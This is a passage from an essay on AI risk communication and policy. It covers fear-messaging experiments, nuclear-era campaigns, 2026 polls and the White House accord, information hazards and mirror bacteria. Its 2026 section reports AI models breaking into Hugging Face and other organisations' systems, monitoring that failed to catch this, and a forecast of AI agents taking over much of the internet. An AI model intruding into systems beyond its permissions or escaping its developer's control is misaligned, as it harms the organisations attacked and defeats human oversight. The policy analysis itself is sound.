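Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for critics' claim that such warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. People still thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. In it, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised concern the most, with 9 percent of its readers rating the risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. That article also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

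All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had the largest average effect, although the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work and found the article more credible. Johanna urges caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the differences.

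Little is known about how long such effects last, because most of these studies questioned people right after the message. An early exception, the Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, tested several essays on AI risk and questioned readers again a month later. The gains from one essay faded much more than those from the others. Even a month is shorter than an election campaign, and a treaty may need public support for decades.

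Even lasting concern might not lead people to support restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed people in nine countries, found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that some people may call AI risky because they think it is important. A citizen who believes that AI is dangerously powerful could also conclude that their own army should have it. Campaigners who want rules may therefore need to explain which rules would help, as well as why people should worry.

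### Do lessons for individuals displace rules?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that their own field was wrong to try to solve social problems one person at a time. They call this approach the "i-frame", for individual, and contrast it with the "s-frame", for system, which changes the rules and incentives that everyone faces. Teaching people to sort their rubbish is an i-frame policy, while a law that makes manufacturers use less packaging is an s-frame one.

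Chater and Loewenstein think that efforts to change individuals achieve little and can reduce support for rules that would achieve more. They argue that companies promote these efforts for this reason. Their best-known example is the personal carbon footprint, an estimate of the emissions from one person's way of life. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, note that the oil company BP developed the approach and environmental agencies promote it despite little evidence that it works.

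Experimental evidence supports the worry about displacement. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a "nudge", which would enrol households in green energy unless they opted out. The nudge seemed to offer a painless solution. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* found a similar effect with education. People who learned which personal choices do the most to cut emissions committed to more effective ones, but became less committed to collective action such as voting and protesting.

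Other behavioural scientists replied that the two approaches can support each other. Legislators seldom pass a costly rule that the public doesn't understand, and research on individuals can help them design rules that people will accept and follow. Vlasceanu and colleagues take this view and treat public support for policy as one of the main things a campaign should try to change. A campaign can also directly teach people about collective action, as the smartphone experiment did.

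The displacement experiments suggest a remedy. Hagmann and colleagues found that support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the nudge would achieve and the tax seemed less costly. The lessons on personal choices gave no figures for the benefits of voting or protesting, and the researchers think such figures might have prevented the loss of commitment.

A campaign about AI is less likely to distract people with personal remedies, because there are hardly any to offer. The greater danger is that politicians will treat the campaign as the remedy. A government could add AI safety lessons to every school timetable at little cost and without offending AI developers, then point to those lessons when someone asks for a law. Teachers could make this harder by explaining the limits of what individuals can do about the danger and how a law could help.

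## From public alarm to government action: nuclear weapons and AI

Voters can worry about a technology for years without legislators passing a law about it. The longest record of such public alarm concerns nuclear weapons, which Americans campaigned against in large numbers in the 1940s, around 1960 and again in the 1980s. Governments met some of the campaigners' demands and ignored others. Mass alarm about AI is much newer, dating mostly from the second half of 2026.

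### The scientists who built the bomb

Many of the physicists who had built the first atomic bomb spent the next year warning people about it. They founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and they wrote *One World or None* (1946), a short book that sold about 100,000 copies. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. Albert Einstein chaired an Emergency Committee that set out to raise a million dollars for public education. The campaigners wanted civilians, not the army, to run atomic research in the United States, and an international body to control it everywhere.

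They got their first wish in August 1946, when Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, having dropped an earlier bill that would have given the military a large role. Congress could do this without any foreign government's agreement, but international control needed Soviet consent, and talks on the rival American and Soviet plans had reached deadlock by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

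The campaign failed even though nearly all Americans knew about the bomb. A 1946 survey for the Social Science Research Council found that 98 percent of adults had heard of it. But polls also showed that most Americans opposed sharing its secrets. The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), argues that the scientists' frightening descriptions may have worked against them, because people who feared a Soviet bomb could easily decide that America needed more bombs. It is hard to know how much the descriptions mattered, since the rivalry with Moscow would have pushed people in that direction anyway. The campaign also had no way to reach Soviet citizens, who could not have voted Stalin out even if it had.

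### Fallout and the test ban

Later, nuclear tests in the open air scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that settled on grass and passed into cows' milk. The body treats it like calcium, so it collects in growing bones and teeth. In 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, which preserve a record of the strontium a child has absorbed. The group collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970. Its first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, showed strontium levels rising among children born in the early 1950s, as testing increased.

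In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Each side could detect an open-air explosion from outside the other's borders, whereas a small underground one could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the ban covered only the tests that each side could check from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

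Historians disagree about how much public pressure contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives protest much of the credit, and quotes President Eisenhower telling advisers in 1958 that world opinion constrained American policy more than the new hydrogen bombs did. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement between the great powers that gave the Soviet Union some assurance that West Germany would not get nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments.

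Wittner's account explains the content of the treaty well, since the treaty stopped the kind of testing that parents feared but did not limit the weapons themselves. Trachtenberg's better explains why the two sides agreed only in 1963, although people had been protesting for years. The government also influenced public opinion. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty, so President Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. By September about 80 percent of Americans approved of the treaty, and the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19.

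The campaign then ended because it had succeeded. Boyer's 1984 essay *From Activism to Apathy* describes how American concern about nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because testing had moved out of sight. The stockpiles remained, and the Soviet one grew enormously.

### The freeze and *The Day After*

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with inspections to confirm it. About a million people rallied in New York for disarmament and a freeze in June 1982. That autumn, voters endorsed a freeze in most of the states that put it on the ballot, and national support in polls was 70 percent or more.

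President Reagan said that some of the people behind the nuclear freeze movement wanted to weaken America. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but voted to fund the new MX missile three weeks later. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. Walter Mondale supported the freeze when he ran for president in 1984, and he lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan.

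Between those votes, on 20 November 1983, the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it, but when the political scientist William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast, they found almost no change in opinions on arms policy or on Reagan. Most viewers must already have believed that a nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about how to prevent one, which the film did not address.

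The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave an unusually conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

Historians also disagree about why Reagan moved towards negotiation. Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits the protests in America and Europe. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), gives more weight to his own fear of an accidental war, especially after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed Soviet commanders. Conservative writers such as Peter Schweizer think the American build-up forced the Soviet Union to bargain. The movement probably did most to get talks started, because Reagan first proposed deep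 cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, as the freeze campaign was gathering support. But the treaty also required a new Soviet leader, whom American voters had no part in choosing.

### The warnings of 2026

The summer's alarm about AI began in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had got into other organisations' systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the July attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the attack had crossed that threshold, but it deactivated the unreleased model involved. Staff at the leading companies petitioned the US government to help prepare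 a way to slow AI development.

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Coxon said that even developers who sincerely fear the technology are afraid to slow down in case a competitor doesn't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If Marks is right, the people best placed to stop have the least to learn from a warning. Amodei's essay on pacing followed a few days later.

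Several pollsters surveyed Americans the following month. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down a Politico survey by how people voted in 2024. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about rules as well as fears in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bull (2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Findings |
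|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity; 48% would pause development and 31% would continue |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival; 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development, and 9% opposed them |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

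The warnings did not necessarily create these large majorities. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the break-ins and Coxon's post. Because the question was about daily life, fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers. Americans also had other dangers in mind. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

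President Trump answered the warnings with six posts on 14 September. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and comparing the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but a company in an assurance game has good reason to ask for such rules, since they would bind its rivals too.

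### The White House accord

Two weeks later Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
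2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The third layer goes further than California's SB 53, and it directly addresses the July attack, because OpenAI's own monitoring did not catch its models in time. But Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended without judging whether they are strict enough. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

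Companies also face no penalty for ignoring the accord. It creates no legal duties, although its text allows that governments may one day turn the measures into law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" but also said that AI firms should police themselves. The only binding document he signed that day was an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said at the meeting that he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but did not name any members or explain what it would do.

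Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes two critics who wanted more than promises. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in the summer that the risks would remain unless something changed companies' incentives to test their models and fix the problems they find. In September, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote in *The Guardian* that people should demand protection from their governments.

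### What had changed by December

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, though members had proposed several. California had gone further than any other government in response to the July attack, with its two laws on auditors, the governor's order and the attorney general's lawsuit. Illinois's audits and the European Union's new powers had been planned before the attack.

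Companies had changed their conduct somewhat more. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, and Altman had promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Six companies had accepted outside audits in principle. But the pauses were short, and no leading developer had agreed to stay behind its rivals.

Governments responded much faster to anger about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in 2026 he announced the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. When a watchdog group found that some permits were still going out, the state shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott still lost his election in November, to a Democrat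 who had described the halt as a pause "in name only".

Like nuclear fallout, data centres matter to politicians because residents can see them, blame them for their electricity bills, and elect officials who can refuse them permits. But local bans would slow AI only if enough places adopted them, because developers can otherwise build elsewhere.

### Why a popular rule can fail

One explanation for the lack of a federal law is that voters care about AI but care more about other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on another AP-NORC survey, from October, that asked people which issues were among the most important to their vote.

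| Issue | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| War with Iran | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Gallup asked registered voters a stricter question in the same month. Thirty percent called data-centre construction "extremely important" to their vote, compared with 29 percent for climate change, which ranked last of the 11 topics, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. The freeze was also weak as a voting issue in 1984, when millions of its supporters must have voted for Reagan.

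AI appears more important to voters in other surveys. UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* reports that a September Emerson poll ranked AI regulation just behind immigration and petrol prices. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks concern about data centres reflects a wider fear of losing work to AI. He may be right, but a candidate can satisfy these voters by stopping a data centre, which does nothing to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control.

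The low priority voters give the issue explains why politicians can safely do nothing, but not why they would want to. When 86 percent of people support a rule and 9 percent oppose it, passing it should win a few votes even if hardly anyone votes on that issue alone. If politicians still don't pass it, somebody with power must have a reason to object.

The companies and investors who profit from AI have an obvious motive to resist government action. Political groups that favour faster development spent heavily on the midterms, but Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that they struggled to turn the money into victories. The industry was also divided, since Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down. Companies that ask for rules can still try to keep them mild. According to Truthout, Anthropic's draft bill would let the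 government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger above a set threshold.

Opposition by a few officials seems to have mattered more than campaign money. More than 100 Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to cancel the pre-election recess so that members could write AI safeguards, but he sent members home to campaign. Trump could veto any safeguards they passed. He calls AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and his financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares. Outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influence his policy, because he would have political reasons to protect a stock market boom even if he owned none.

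Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance reject tighter controls on AI. Trump's stated reason is that the United States should compete with China instead of adopting rules that could slow the industry. His voters seem less sure. In the Politico survey, 44 percent of those who had voted for him in 2024 wanted to pause AI development, and 40 percent wanted it to continue. But respondents may not have considered what China would do during a pause. In the 1980s, support for the nuclear freeze dropped sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might be able to cheat.

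Comparing governments helps to separate these explanations. Californians also worry about the cost of living, and most leading American AI companies are headquartered there, yet the state passed laws within two months of the July attack. If low priority or lobbying were enough to prevent action, either should have prevented it in California. California's governor did not have to win a race with China and did not think the danger was a hoax. The comparison is limited because the new state laws place little burden on developers, and nobody knows whether California would have passed a law that made them wait.

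The Trump administration's restrictions on several AI models in the two months before the petition fit the same pattern. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities. No public campaign had asked for this. The administration was willing to hold back American companies when it thought a model was too dangerous to release freely, and it used powers designed to keep technology out of foreign hands. Fear of rivals can evidently lead a government to restrain AI companies as well as rush them, but officials decided when to impose these restrictions, with few rules and little explanation.

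### Whether it is too early to judge

Five months is a short time to expect a law. Nine years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the partial test ban, and seven between Forsberg's proposal and the missile treaty of 1987. The fallout campaign would have looked like a failure in the summer of 1954. The midterms may also have changed what Congress will do. Democrats won control, and candidates who had taken a hard line on data centres ended long periods of Republican rule in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) predicts stricter rules.

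So the lack of a federal law in December 2026 is weak evidence that public alarm cannot produce one. What governments did in those months is better evidence, because it matches the nuclear record. In both cases, governments acted sooner on harm that voters could see near their homes and on matters that one government could settle alone. International control of the bomb failed in 1946 despite a large, well-informed audience, and campaigners in the 1960s won a ban only on tests that each side could detect from a distance.

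A campaign as slow as the one against nuclear testing may also be too late for AI. Campaigners against fallout could take nine years because each test did a little more damage and left time to object to the next. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He could be wrong by years, and such forecasts are hard to check. But if he is even roughly right, the new Congress that meets in January 2027 will have months to act, and any bill it passes will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

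## When disclosure and warnings add to the danger

Some true information makes a danger worse. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Such information may give an attacker facts he needs, or it may only draw attention to a dangerous thing by showing that it is possible or worth having. A burglar can use the code to a house alarm, but he can also use a neighbour's remark that the house is full of gold, even though it contains nothing about how to get in.

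Bostrom explains that an attacker has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find an effective one, and that experts shorten the search when they publicly discuss their society's greatest weaknesses. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Al-Qaeda then started a small programme to develop them, though it seems to have achieved little before the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

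Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin reported that they had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread between people. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the US government had requested and funded the experiments because health officials wanted to know how the virus might evolve.

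That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. Its chair, Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous". The board worried about attackers, but it also feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely, according to a *Nature* report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012).

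Three months later the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought that neither paper would let anyone misuse the research soon, and that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to withhold useful facts about a shared disease. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help an attacker, and doubted that the benefits would come soon because health officials could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

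Members on both sides wanted a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate need for them. The journal *Science* had asked for the same thing, according to National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, but nobody had built such a system, and the board saw legal obstacles to it. That left a choice between telling everyone and telling almost no one. Both papers came out by June 2012. Nobody appears to have misused them since, but such attacks are rare anyway, so this is weak evidence that the majority was right.

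Leaving the decision to each laboratory would be risky because only one has to misjudge the danger for a discovery to become public. Suppose 20 laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

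The board concluded that governments should look for such dangers early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. A policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July goes much further. It bars federal funding for research that makes germs more dangerous, for instance by helping them spread or infect new species, so the government would probably not pay for the ferret experiments today. However, the policy can't stop privately funded work without new legislation, and it generally allows researchers to design new germs on a computer. Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

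### When publication helps defenders more

Publishing a weakness can be the safest choice if defenders can fix it quickly. Suppose ten criminal gangs know of a software flaw and would exploit it for a year if nobody published it, which makes 3,650 gang-days of danger. If a researcher publishes the flaw, a thousand gangs learn of it. The danger falls to 3,000 gang-days if users install a fix within three days, but rises to about 30,000 if the fix takes a month.

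Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more depends on factors such as whether attackers would have found it anyway and whether an adequate defence is possible. In software, both are often true. They warn that AI researchers have adopted the habits of computer security without checking that the same conditions hold. A company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but it can't correct the beliefs of people fooled by a convincing fake video that quickly.

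In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a freely downloadable AI model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a commercial chatbot. They found that most research on misuse had not measured this. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after extensive retraining and was no worse at other tasks, but it could use dangerous facts supplied in a question. This suggests that scientists could keep some papers open to human readers while developers kept them out of training data. Models trained on those papers might explain them to people who lack the expertise to follow them.

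### Did warnings about AI recruit the people now racing?

By February 2023, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could kill everyone. That month Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

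The history supports much of this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first large investors, through a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and helped found OpenAI the following year. Altman had written to him that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on AI risk, led their first large funding round.

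Altman's message to Musk shows how a warning can encourage a race. Altman took the danger seriously but thought there was almost no chance that others would hold back. That belief is reason enough to race even in an assurance game, where each side would prefer to hold back if the others did too.

There is also good evidence that the race would have happened anyway. Google started a deep learning team in 2011, and by the end of 2012 large companies were bidding for the field's leading researchers, after neural networks had beaten older methods at recognising images. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. None of this depended on anyone fearing extinction. Demis Hassabis had wanted to build AI long before he met Thiel. Altman is also not a neutral witness, since Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's harshest critics and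 the remark may have been partly a taunt.

The warnings about AI very probably influenced who founded the leading companies, but it is much less certain that they brought powerful AI closer. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to hurry, so the warnings may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years. They also persuaded many people to work on AI safety, and without them the same race might have started later among people who worried less about the risks.

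### A warning about organisms nobody had built

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, and nobody has made one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. The scientists could not rule out that an escaped mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share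 of plant and animal species, including people. Most had started as sceptics. David Relman, one of the 38, says in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that they had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their logic but could not.

Publishing drew attention to a possible weapon. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which accompanied the article, acknowledges this and gives two reasons for going ahead. The first is that well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably have built the organism. Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to make mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. Scientists had briefly pointed out the danger in *Science* in 1992, but this had evidently not been enough to deter such work.

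The second reason is that hardly anyone could misuse the warning yet. James Smith, another of the 38, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that making mirror life is estimated to cost $500 million to $1 billion, and that most specialists think it is 10 to 30 years away. Terrorists can't run a project of that size alone. The readers most able to build a mirror bacterium were scientists and funders who did not want to cause a disaster, and a warning could change their plans while the technical barriers were still high.

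Scientists responded quickly. More than a hundred met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in the summer of 2025, and further meetings followed. Ireland reports that the article's co-authors do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have refused to pay for the work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition.

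Governments have done less. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, but only in a footnote. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment describes an international working group that is drafting policy recommendations, but there is still no global ban.

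Restraint on mirror bacteria came easily because few people stood to lose by it. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* says the large investment needed would yield only new knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. A laboratory that gave up mirror bacteria had little reason to fear a rival that didn't, except as a danger to everyone. The scientists who had wanted to build them were making a mistake, as in Bostrom's Type 0 vulnerability, and were not trapped in a race. People who read a warning about AI, by contrast, also learn that there is a great prize to be won.

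Agreement is weaker where restraint would mean giving up greater benefits. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could make useful molecules easier to manufacture but would also bring mirror life closer. Ireland describes a split between biosecurity specialists, who tend to be more cautious, and people in medicine and biotechnology, who fear losing valuable research. Some of the science is also unsettled, because nobody has thoroughly tested whether immune systems would fail to detect a mirror bacterium.

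Smith does not expect goodwill to be enough forever. He cites human gene editing, where a norm allowed research right up to the point scientists were not supposed to cross, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Smith therefore wants rules that stop work several steps before a living mirror cell.

### Fatalism and fatigue

Warnings could also lead people to give up. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 56 percent thought humanity was doomed because of climate change. But the survey can't show that warnings caused this belief or that the belief stopped anyone from acting. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of frightening messages, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average the messages changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and they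 worked better when they told people what they could do. Most of the messages concerned dangers that individuals can do something about, such as smoking, so warnings about AI may be less effective.

Fatigue is easier to demonstrate. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of dozens of countries found that 40 percent of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. Campaigners who need the public's attention for a decade can't count on keeping it.

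### Choosing whom to tell

The bird flu board wanted a compromise between publication and secrecy, now often called tiered disclosure, in which each audience gets only the information it needs to act.

| Information | Who gets it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists and how serious it could be | Everyone | Demand rules, or stop funding the work |
| Full test results and reports of incidents | Regulators and inspectors | Order changes and check them |
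| Methods that could help an attacker | A few vetted specialists | Build defences |

It is hard to judge how much disclosure is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects advice from more than a dozen biosecurity experts. One would inform the public only when absolutely necessary, while another wants more open discussion of threats. Giving inspectors access also creates a security risk, because they can leak secrets.

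Withholding information makes mistakes harder to catch. In 2013, Californian scientists announced a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism. They withheld its genetic sequence because, according to The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (2016), its toxin had no antidote. Government scientists later obtained the strain and found that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The danger was much smaller than the discoverers had thought, but outsiders could not show this until they had the strain.

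Secrecy does the most harm to public trust. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they have a selfish reason to see publication as a threat. AI companies also have a commercial reason, since a fact that would help an attacker may embarrass the company or help a competitor. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues measured a similar problem with vaccines in experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered that trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

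An independent inspector could read the unredacted documents and tell the public whether each omission was justified. The American policy on dangerous biology takes a small step in this direction by requiring its outside review body to report every year on the advice it gives, though it may leave out sensitive details. But people who distrust the inspector as much as the company would still have no way to check the inspector's judgment.

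## National rules that change developers' incentives

The AI developer in the earlier example expected to gain $9 billion from a step that would leave the world $90 billion worse off on average, and publishing the figures did not change its decision. A government can change the developer's incentives by forbidding the step, making the developer pay for the harm, or reducing the reward for coming first. But for any of these rules, the government needs information that the developer usually holds, so disclosure still matters under regulation.

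### Approval before release

Licensing stops a developer from selling a model until a regulator approves it, as with new medicines. The $10 billion in revenue then depends on convincing the regulator, so the developer gains by making the model safer and handing over evidence of its safety.

The penalty for ignoring the regulator has to be larger than the gain from doing so. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test and approve advanced models, with a fine of $1 million a day for companies that released one without complying. At that rate, the fines would take 27 years to cancel a gain of $10 billion.

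Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that such rules use up time and money that could keep American AI ahead. It quotes Dean Ball, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". If a new model would be worth $10 billion a year to its users, a 60-day review would cost them about $1.6 billion. A review that reliably prevented a $100 trillion disaster would be worth that cost if the chance of disaster were above 0.0016 percent. People who think the chance is far lower, or that examiners would miss the danger, can reasonably oppose the review.

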